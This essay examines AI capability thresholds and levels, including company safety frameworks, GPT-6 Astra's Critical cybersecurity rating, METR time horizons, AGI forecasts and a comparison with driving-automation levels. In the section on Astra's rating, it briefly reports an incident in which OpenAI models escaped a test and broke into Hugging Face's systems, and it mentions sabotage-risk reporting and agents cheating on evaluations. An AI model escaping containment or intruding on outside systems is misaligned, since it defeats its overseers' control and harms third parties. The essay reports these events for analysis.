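OpenAI decided in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was below High capability for AI research. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model found and resolved 32 of 41 real bugs (78.05%) from OpenAI's research, each of which had originally taken its researchers hours or days to fix. The score was below the level OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability.

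Debugging is important in research, but the condition for High concerns how much a model helps every researcher. OpenAI's internal survey comes closer to measuring that. In it, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the company's latest model to a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. If their answers are a fair guide, the latest model was at or near the High threshold. But the survey is small, and researchers' preferences may not reflect how much faster their research goes.

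In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier threshold for AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, doing some of the work the threshold would have required without waiting for a definite answer. This is a sensible way to handle a vague condition, at least when the safeguard is a small burden compared with the harm it might prevent.

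#### Judges and appeals

All three companies judge their own models. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, criticizes the company for relying on internal judgment with little external accountability.

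Companies use outside testers less for AI research than for other risks. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* notes that AI self-improvement was the only risk category for which OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 listed no outside evaluator. The same is true of the Astra report. SecureBio tested the model's biological abilities and Irregular tested its ability to attack computer systems, but the five tests of AI research were OpenAI's own.

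Anthropic gives outsiders the largest formal role. Once a model crosses the AI research threshold, Anthropic must publish a risk report. If the public version leaves out important information, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish comments on it. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve them.

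A reviewer can publicly disagree with Anthropic's decision but, unlike an appeal body, cannot reverse it. The requirement starts only when Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, so it does not guard against Anthropic deciding too late, which is the error that would benefit the company. The Trust can ask for a review earlier, and employees can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy.

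#### Consequences that depend on competitors

A threshold also becomes weaker if the company can change what happens when a model crosses it. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025). Google DeepMind may accept less security than it recommends if other companies protect similar models no better. It also allows development to continue after a model crosses either of its AI research thresholds, because it requires a safety case only before using or releasing the model.

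Anthropic's first policy was stricter. According to GovAI, the company promised to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that approach with one that separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow unilaterally. If it has a clear lead over its competitors, it still promises to delay a highly capable model until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

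Anthropic's reason is that if careful companies stopped and careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace. That is a real problem, and outsiders can't rely on a promise that a company won't keep. But the new approach makes it harder for outsiders to predict what Anthropic will do at a threshold, because they would also need to know how it sees its competitors.

### GPT-6 Astra's "Critical" rating

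OpenAI rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attacks on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

Outside experts were already arguing about this threshold in July 2026, after OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who argued that if the incident was not Critical, OpenAI had to explain "how this threshold works". Another expert suggested that a model might first have to gain much deeper control of an operating system, but neither expert had a way to get a ruling. OpenAI had rated its newest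 model at the time, GPT-5.6, only High.

Astra was a different model and played no part in the Hugging Face incident. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in its next model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that Astra had them. In one test, Astra received a browser's source code and a goal, and OpenAI's experts were not allowed to give it ideas. It developed a working attack in 29 hours. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a second test, Astra took less than 12 hours to find a way to gain full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

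These results are impressive, but they don't show whether Astra could attack "many" such systems. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A company that wanted a less strict rating could have used that finding to defend a High rating. OpenAI chose the stricter rating, although it meant more work and a later release.

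#### What the rating changed

Because of the rating, OpenAI had to apply safeguards while it was still developing the model. It encrypted saved versions of Astra, monitored everything the model did with tools, and required it to pass alignment tests before employees could use it widely. OpenAI paused internal work that didn't comply. It also delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks, though some of this delay came from the Hugging Face incident, after which OpenAI stopped certain training for two weeks.

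For customers, the main effect was on who could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI first limited such use to a small group of testers and planned to extend it to approved security experts through a program called Daybreak Blue. Other customers got the same model with safeguards that block most of this work. The table shows the share of tasks each model completed with ordinary access and with Daybreak Blue.

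| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol (High) | GPT-6 Astra (Critical) |
|---|---|---|
| Writing an attack to prove that a flaw is real | 5% → 90% | 2.4% → 92% |
| Simulating attacks to test defenses | 8% → 66% | 7.4% → 76.9% |

Astra was about 38 times as likely to complete the first kind of task for an approved expert as for an ordinary customer. But the gap was already large for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated only High, so the division between ordinary and approved users predates the Critical rating. That rating added the initial period with a few testers and somewhat tightened the rules for ordinary users, but it had larger effects on how OpenAI developed and monitored the model.

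Daybreak Blue also leaves some restrictions in place. With it, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes a further tier, Daybreak Red, which offers specially trained models for authorized research on software flaws.

The Critical threshold had a stated condition, a judge and a consequence, and the consequence took effect. But the judge was not independent, and there was no appeal. A security researcher who thought Astra's safeguards were too weak, or a company that thought they were too strict, could take the complaint only to OpenAI.

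### Declaring "the AGI era"

OpenAI released Astra with its Critical rating on 3 September 2026, and Brockman ended a press briefing that day with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). Asked whether Astra was AGI, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and said that, for him personally, "I do think we're there." He did not formally declare on OpenAI's behalf that Astra was AGI.

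Days earlier, Altman had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and, at best, "an irrelevant marketing term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. Both men could be sincere, since one person can believe a system fits a vague word while another thinks the word is useless. But the cybersecurity rating was a much better guide to what OpenAI was claiming about Astra.

No payment, license or safeguard depended on Brockman's words. Under the terms in force until April, a formal declaration by OpenAI would have gone to the expert panel, and Microsoft would have had a strong reason to contest it, so Brockman would probably have chosen his words more carefully. In September he could be vague even about the date, and wrote that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one", as Business Today reported. It is hard to say what evidence would prove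 him wrong, since any of three models could mark the beginning.

Gary Marcus's objection to Jensen Huang's post, which Brockman had shared, also applies to this kind of announcement. Marcus called the post an attempted "takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat" and said that "declaring victory without a definition simply muddies the waters". He said Astra met only one or two of the requirements in his own ten-point definition.

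Marcus's requirements are open to dispute, as Forrester's criticism showed, but his objection does not depend on them. People can check a claim, and argue over whether its test was the right one, only if the claim states a test, such as his ten points or $100 billion in profits. OpenAI's charter had a definition that Brockman could have used, but he did not offer evidence that Astra meets it.

Brockman had praised a better approach in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded shortly before the launch. He recalled reading Alan Turing's 1950 paper as a young programmer. Turing considered "intelligent" too poorly defined to argue about, so he proposed testing whether a person in conversation could tell the machine from a human. Brockman said Turing had "very smartly sidestepped the question".

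## Forecasting when a level will be reached

Turing's approach also works for forecasts. Suppose two people each give "Level 4 by the end of 2027" a 70% chance. One means AI that helps chemists invent materials, and the other means AI that makes Nobel-winning discoveries alone. At the end of 2027, they could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether the forecast came true. Forecasters avoid this by writing resolution criteria, the conditions that decide the answer, before anyone knows the outcome.

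### Turning "Level 4" into a question

Criteria for OpenAI's Level 4 (Innovators) have to cover the system, the fields, the number of contributions, the help people may give, the judge and the date. The table gives a loose and a strict version, both invented. (A question about Google DeepMind's Level 4 would also need a set of tasks, a comparison group and a rule for combining scores.)

| Term | Loose version | Strict version |
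|---|---|---|
| System | Any AI system | One named model with fixed software, open to outside testers |
| Fields | One | Three, at least one of which needs experiments |
| Contributions | One | Two in each field |
| Human help | Any, if the AI supplies something essential | People may set the problem and run experiments that the AI designs, but may not supply ideas or pick out the successes |
| Judge | The question's author, using specialists' published opinions | A panel from each field with no financial stake, using full logs |
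| Date | 31 December 2027 | 31 December 2027 |

The loose question would have resolved "yes" in May 2026 with the disproof of the unit distance conjecture. The work on the Riemann hypothesis would also have been enough, even though Alpöge steered it.

The strict question would still be open in December 2026. Mathematics should be the easiest field, but OpenAI had not released the model behind its 372 results from October, and it chose which results to publish. The best-known findings in biology came from other systems and also had problems, such as the dispute over Anthropic's CRISPR-like enzymes.

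Even the strict version needs more detail. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic used Claude to cut the Riemann proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. That is useful work, but a judge would need a rule on whether a shorter proof of the same theorem counts as another contribution. The criteria should also specify the default answer if a company withholds its logs. Defaulting to "no" could miss a company that has reached Level 4, while defaulting to "yes" could give a company credit for work that people did.

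Requiring a system to qualify in several fields can greatly lower the probability. Suppose a forecaster gives a system an 80% chance of qualifying in mathematics, 40% in physics and 30% in biology. If the three were independent, the chance of all three would be 9.6%. It could be as high as 30% if any system that qualified in biology was certain to qualify in the other two. The same forecaster could therefore consistently give the loose version 99% and the strict version 15%, and either number could appear in a headline as the chance of "Level 4".

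### Early forecasts of AI discoveries

In June 2025 Sam Altman wrote that systems able to come up with novel insights would probably arrive in 2026. In mathematics they did, as the unit distance proof shows. But Altman did not say which field he meant or who would judge, and a generous reader could have counted AlphaEvolve's 2025 scheduling rule as a novel insight before 2026 began. He deserves credit for the direction and the timing, but he would deserve more if he had named an unsolved problem.

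In January 2026 Kevin Weil, the OpenAI vice president who had withdrawn his claim about the Erdős problems, said that models were not yet at the level of groundbreaking discovery. He was describing the present, so later events do not prove him wrong. As a forecast for the year, however, his remark would have been much too cautious, because the unit distance result came four months later and a Millennium Prize problem was solved in September.

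Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, were more accurate on a narrower question. In January 2025, they gave a 90% chance that before 2030 an AI could convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can verify, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. The forecast looks good, since AI has since produced enormous computer-verifiable proofs in Lean.

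The forecast has not clearly come true, because of the word "arbitrary". Many of OpenAI's own October results, for example, came without complete Lean certificates. If "arbitrary" means every proof in the literature, a single failure would make the forecast false. A test on a random sample of papers, with a stated pass mark, would be much easier to judge.

### OpenAI's dated goals

OpenAI has set itself deadlines of September 2026 for an intern-level AI research assistant and March 2028 for a "legitimate AI researcher". Altman announced both goals in an October 2025 livestream, as Harvey (2025) reported in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*.

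On 6 September 2026, OpenAI declared that it had met the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) pointed out that the company set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the result.

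The definition is easy to meet because it sets no minimum success rate and no limit on human direction. A system that finished one in ten three-day tasks, with a researcher correcting it every hour, would arguably qualify. Given its agents' measured success on research tasks, the company probably met its own definition. Someone who pictured an intern who could finish most assignments alone would reasonably disagree.

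Some of the supporting evidence measures how much OpenAI uses agents. Before June, agents ran for less time than people worked, but by mid-August they were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) notes that this shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. A day that an agent spends on a failed experiment counts as much as a day spent on a successful one.

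The 2028 goal needs a clearer definition before its deadline. Harvey described the future researcher as AI that could handle entire research projects autonomously. In September 2026, OpenAI described it as a system that works "under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment. Supervision could mean that a person can stop a dangerous experiment, or that a person chooses every experiment. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

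OpenAI could remove the ambiguity now. For example, it could let an outside panel choose 20 research questions and give the system a fixed budget for each. Supervisors could stop a project for safety but not suggest ideas. The goal would count as met if independent researchers reproduced useful results from at least 10 projects.

An outside test of ordinary work suggests that the deadline is not certain to be met. Epoch AI tried Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch studies AI rather than building it, so these results are only a rough guide to how well the models would do research at OpenAI.

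### METR's time horizon

METR, an evaluation organization, measures AI agents by their time horizon, which can keep growing, instead of by a yes-or-no milestone. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs. An agent with a two-hour horizon may take less than two hours on such a task, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

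METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the calculation, which uses more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays specialists to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, for example, the task counts as four hours long (the square root of 2 × 8). Each agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check for runs in which it cheated. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as:

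*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%, averaged over different tasks. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of two to three hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

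The table uses METR's estimates, including figures collected by Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
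| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

Even a forecaster who followed this measure closely underestimated how fast it would rise. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between about 15 and 40 hours. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours, and in March Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already looked much too conservative. She also warned against taking the 12-hour estimate literally. Lee points out that the confidence intervals for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 overlap so much that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artifact.

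#### Very long tasks

The intervals are wide because METR had few tasks that the best models could not do. To find where a model starts failing, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't. It also had to estimate how long many of the longest tasks take people, since paying several experts to spend a week on each would be very expensive. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

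A forecast based on these numbers is correspondingly uncertain. The long-run trend is one doubling every six to seven months, but FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that some forecasters now use four months. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, a four-month doubling time gives a one-month horizon (167 working hours) in May 2027, and a seven-month doubling time gives April 2028. Using the whole confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as the starting point widens the range to between July 2026 and January 2029.

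Better measurements would not remove all of this uncertainty, because METR's tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve other people. A researcher who helped develop the measure made this point for METR (2026). A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can do a three-year project with regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do one alone. METR had no tasks with repeated human feedback, so its results could not distinguish between the two.

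*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 2026) reports results on longer and more open-ended tasks (summarized in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on work that required judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Even so, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on test design, while those of a year earlier were clearly below it.

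#### Other kinds of work

A model's horizon can vary greatly between kinds of work. METR found that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, horizons would be years to decades for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but only hours or days at 90% reliability.

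A time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. In October, OpenAI's internal success rates on research tasks were 46% for tasks of two to four hours and 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. If we treat these as the rates for three-hour and six-hour tasks, METR's curve gives a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 20 minutes and an 80% horizon of only about 17 minutes. This is a rough calculation from two points, but Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives similar 80% horizons of 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear requests and faulty tools, and nine minutes at Google.

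Naam contrasts these with the horizons that forecasters infer from benchmarks, which are about 33 times OpenAI's figure. Part of the gap arises because METR's comparison uses specialists who are new to each task, and Naam notes that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. Correcting for the full tenfold difference would shrink the gap to about threefold. Vague instructions and results that nobody can check automatically could easily account for the rest.

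In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin raises a different objection to the human comparison. He argues that the sample of people is very small and drawn too heavily from the researchers' own peers. That could shift all the horizons up or down, but it is a weaker objection to the trend, since a constant error in the human times would leave the doubling time unchanged.

The time horizon is therefore a good way to track progress on well-defined software work, but a poor substitute for a question about Level 4, because a system could have a one-year horizon for rewriting old programs without ever producing an original idea.

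### AI 2027 and its successor

Some forecasters use abilities in AI research as milestones, much as the companies' safety policies do. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI speeds up its own development. In the story, AI becomes better than people at coding, then at AI research as a whole, and then at practically everything, all within months.

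Kokotajlo's median forecast for this rapid self-improvement had already moved to 2028 before *AI 2027* was published, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The team kept 2027 in the title because he still considered it the most likely year. A year can be more likely than any other even if the chance of the event happening by the end of it is below 50%.

The team, now called the AI Futures Project, has replaced the story's dates with a mathematical model. The model's main early milestone is the Automated Coder, reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. FutureSearch, which had worked on the original forecasts and expected a later date, reports that his colleague Eli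 Lifland moved his forecast by about the same amount, mainly because time horizons were growing faster and coding agents had impressed him in real use.

The model's dates have changed only slightly since, but its method has changed more. Time horizons turned out to be a weak basis for forecasting, because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. METR's researcher noted that changing one assumption about how quickly horizons will accelerate can move the date anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

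The forecasters now give more weight to uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programming. Kokotajlo's median estimates in mid-2026 were a current uplift of 2 and a required uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, with the extra speed (uplift minus 1) doubling every five months. Growing the extra speed from 1 to 19 would take about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of spring 2028. If the uplift was really only 1.2, it would take 33 months, until spring 2029, so even a large error in the starting uplift moves the date by only about a year. A longer doubling time would matter more. If it were ten months, the original 21 months would become 42.

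All these dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, without a government or company deliberately slowing it down. Another forecaster on the team was less confident and gave the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035.

The Automated Coder milestone is hard to resolve because it depends on what a company would do in a situation that may never arise. Surveys can provide indirect evidence. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If engineers and managers gave similar answers, the figure would have to reach 100% of the software engineers to meet the milestone. But saying in a survey that you would give up colleagues for three months is much easier than dismissing them.

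Whether progress is keeping up with the *AI 2027* scenario depends on the measure. In 2026 its forecasters estimated progress at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace. In November, METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025 (uncertainty range roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers this pace several months ahead of the scenario.

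Naam reaches nearly the opposite conclusion because the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents complete reliably grew much more slowly from June to October than the scenario implied. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the faster progress. These results can all be true if AI saves researchers a lot of time on many small tasks while people still do the long ones. Fast progress would then be weak evidence that AI can run a whole research project.

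### The Marcus–Brundage bet

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, chose a checklist instead of one milestone. Under a bet they made on 30 December 2024, Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list the tasks, which are, in shortened form:

1. Follow a new film and answer questions about its plot and characters.
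2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without inventing facts.
4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description or by working with a non-expert.
7. Write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and non-fiction.
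8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries.
10. Convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can verify.

Tasks 7 to 9 allow little or no human involvement. Marcus and Brundage later narrowed task 10 to proofs that rely on results already in formal libraries, and suggested requiring AI to succeed on 20 papers out of 20. These changes solve much of the problem with the word "arbitrary" in the Metaculus question.

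Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if Brundage wins, and Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if he loses. At those odds, Brundage needed to be at least 91% confident of winning to expect to come out ahead, but Metaculus forecasters gave him a 17% chance in January 2025. Less money is at stake than it seems, because both men promised to donate their amounts whatever happens. The result affects only which charities receive the money and who is publicly shown to be right.

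The criteria cover most of the terms in the Level 4 questions. Both men have to agree on the judges, who may consult anyone and take months to decide. Ten completely separate systems would not count, but some tailoring to each task is allowed within reasonable limits, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. AI can also pass a task that nobody has tried if the judges conclude that AI could have done it by the deadline. This prevents Brundage from losing just because no company wanted to build an AI novelist, but it makes the verdict depend more on the judges' opinions.

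Brundage can miss only two tasks, so AI must succeed on at least one of tasks 7 to 9, which cover books, screenplays and discoveries. Mowshowitz observed in November 2026 that AI was still "remarkably bad" at writing, so discovery seems to be Brundage's best chance. If AI fails at both books and screenplays, it must pass every other task. Judges might accept one of the year's mathematical breakthroughs as Nobel-caliber, although there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. The Riemann proof would be a poor choice, because Alpöge contributed far more than "little or no human involvement" allows.

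Other tasks are closer than they were in 2024. GPT-6.2 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that AI can learn unfamiliar games, but the benchmark uses small abstract puzzles, while the task covers almost any new commercial game. Marcus's low count for GPT-6 Astra is not an independent verdict, because he is a party to the bet. OpenAI's grade for its own intern has the same problem.

A win for Brundage would be good evidence of generality, but it would not necessarily show that AI had reached OpenAI's Level 4. AI could pass eight tasks, including books and screenplays, and still fail at scientific discovery. Brundage could also lose even if AI made great scientific discoveries in 2027, because it might still invent facts in obituaries, misread novels and write dull screenplays.

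## Deciding whether to use a ladder at all

AI can pass the tasks on Marcus and Brundage's list in any order, and a system that writes a poor obituary still gets credit for a good proof. A ladder requires stronger assumptions about how abilities are related. Its levels should come in a fixed order, and a system at one level should be able to do everything the lower levels require. People who read "Level 4 of 5" may also assume that the steps are about the same size and that a single scale can represent all the abilities involved.

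### The order of the levels

Bloomberg describes OpenAI's Level 2 as solving problems as well as a person with a doctorate, and Level 3 as acting for a user over several days. Critics of the ladder point out that people don't acquire abilities in this order. Many people without a doctorate work independently for days, and many grocery stores, taxi companies and factories employ nobody with one. An AI might therefore run a taxi company (Level 5) without inventing anything (Level 4), or invent something without being able to work alone for several days (Level 3). Goldman suggested in 2024 that OpenAI might skip a level or two on its way to AGI.

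A model could plausibly be an Innovator but a bad Agent, because a discovery needs only one success, while an agent has to get nearly every step right. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a conjecture on each independent attempt, and a computer checks the proofs. In 500 attempts, it has a 99% chance of finding at least one proof. Suppose the same model also pays a company's bills, a job with 200 steps, each of which it gets right 99% of the time. It will finish without a mistake only about 13% of the time, and the company can't discard the failures because the money has already gone out.

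Results from 2026 fit this picture. OpenAI published hundreds of new mathematical results in October, the same month its agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks unaided. The comparison is rough, since the two figures may come from different models. But the model that produced the unit distance proof reasoned to an answer in one go, without having to act in the outside world.

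Other discoveries do depend on agency. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof took about 10,000 agents working at once, and a system that made discoveries in a laboratory would have to plan and adjust experiments for weeks. OpenAI's order of levels may therefore be about right for experimental science but wrong for much of mathematics.

A system may be able to reach Level 4 on OpenAI's ladder without reaching Level 3, so anyone who uses the ladder should treat it as a checklist and report each level separately, for example "meets 1, 2 and 4, but not 3". Google DeepMind's performance levels don't have this problem, because a system at the 99th percentile on a set of tasks is necessarily above the 90th and the 50th on the same tasks.

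### The size of the steps

The size of a step between levels depends on the unit used to measure it, so a system at Level 4 of 5 is not 80% of the way to the top. On Google DeepMind's ladder, the step from Level 2 to Level 3 is 40 percentile points, and the step from Level 3 to Level 4 is nine. If skill follows a bell curve, the two steps are nearly equal in standard deviations (a measure of how much people differ), at 1.28 and 1.04.

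The size of the step to Level 5 depends on how good the world's best person at the task is. The best of 1,000 people with the skill will typically be about 0.9 standard deviations above the Level 4 threshold, and the best of a million about 2.5 above.

Equal steps could also take unequal amounts of time. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) warn in *Position*, the conference version of their paper on the levels, that progress between levels may be nonlinear, and that a system able to learn new skills might reach the next level much faster. A forecaster who fits a straight line to level numbers plotted against dates is therefore assuming a steady pace that the ladder's designers doubt. OpenAI's steps have no unit, so nobody can say whether the step from Agents to Innovators is larger than the step from Chatbots to Reasoners.

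### Several abilities on one line

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel graded four systems from 0 to 5 on each of four scales. One of the scales, efficacy, measures how much a system can affect its surroundings.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
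| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

These systems are old, but they show the difficulty. Claude scores at least as high as ChatGPT and AlphaGo on every scale, and the car scores at least as high as AlphaGo. The other three of the six pairs have no clear order. For instance, the car scores higher than Claude on autonomy and efficacy but lower on generality. To rank all four on one line, someone has to decide how much generality is worth a point of autonomy, and a taxi company would decide differently from a publisher.

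Defenders of ladders can answer that a good ladder measures such things separately, as Google DeepMind's does with performance, generality and autonomy. Lassiter and Bent also describe a scale that grades autonomy by the user's role. Its designers argue that developers can set an AI's autonomy independently of its capability. This is a good answer to the objection as it applies to OpenAI's ladder, which puts problem-solving, acting and inventing on a single scale.

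Separate scales can still hide differences. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give an efficacy of 3 both to an agent with comprehensive control of a simulation and to one with limited control of physical objects. A safety regulator would treat a program that dominates a video game differently from a robot that can move a few real levers. Splitting efficacy into two scales would fix this, but either new scale could still hide differences. It makes sense to stop splitting once the remaining differences would not change anybody's decision.

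A ladder can also combine separate scales into a single level. For example, *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* sets minimum autonomy scores of 0.6, 0.75, 0.9 and 1 for four successive levels, and minimum generality scores of 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 1. A system that scored 0.95 for autonomy and 0.4 for generality would reach only the first of these levels. A high score on one scale therefore can't make up for a low score on another, but a reader who sees only the level can't tell which score held the system back.

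### The comparison with driving

In their 2023 abstract, Morris and colleagues hoped their levels would be useful in the same way as the levels of autonomous driving. SAE first published the driving levels in 2014, so there are now 12 years of evidence about how a ladder affects a field.

The driving levels mainly describe how a person and a car share the driving. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. At Level 3, it drives itself under defined conditions, but a person must take over after an alert. At Level 4, no person has to take over. A level applies to the feature in use rather than the whole vehicle, and it depends on the role each party is supposed to have, however well they perform it (SAE, 2026). For example, a driver who ignores the road while using Level 1 cruise control is still the driver. The Autopian, a car site, criticizes the numbers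 because they can be mistaken for a ranking of the machine's ability.

Products also don't necessarily arrive in the order of their level numbers. Waymo offered Level 4 taxis in 2020, a year before Honda sold the first Level 3 car, according to Kommersant's *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*. No system had reached Level 5 by early 2026.

Some carmakers have moved back down from Level 3. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the updated 7 Series, that analysts expect Mercedes-Benz to do the same with two of its models, and that Stellantis shelved its system in 2025. Level 3 equipment cost €6,000–7,000 and, until recently, worked only in good weather, at up to 60 km/h, on approved German motorways. The manufacturer also becomes liable at Level 3. Advanced Level 2 systems, which carmakers call "Level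 2+", leave responsibility with the driver and can offer hands-free driving on many more roads.

#### What the critics say

In *It's Time to Rethink Levels of Automation for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Stayton and Stilgoe (2020) argue that the levels now serve developers much more than the public. A rising series of numbers suggests that more autonomy is always better and leaves out the conditions in which a vehicle works. Waymo's minivans on public roads in Arizona and slow shuttles on their own track at Heathrow Airport were both "Level 4", although they had little else in common. Stayton and Stilgoe would rather developers describe the places, infrastructure and road rules that each system needs.

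Customers also find the levels hard to use. In the surveys behind *Towards a human centric taxonomy of automation types*, people were best at telling apart the extremes of automation, whether they used SAE's six levels or a proposed replacement. The paper suggests telling customers only whether they are "driving" or "riding".

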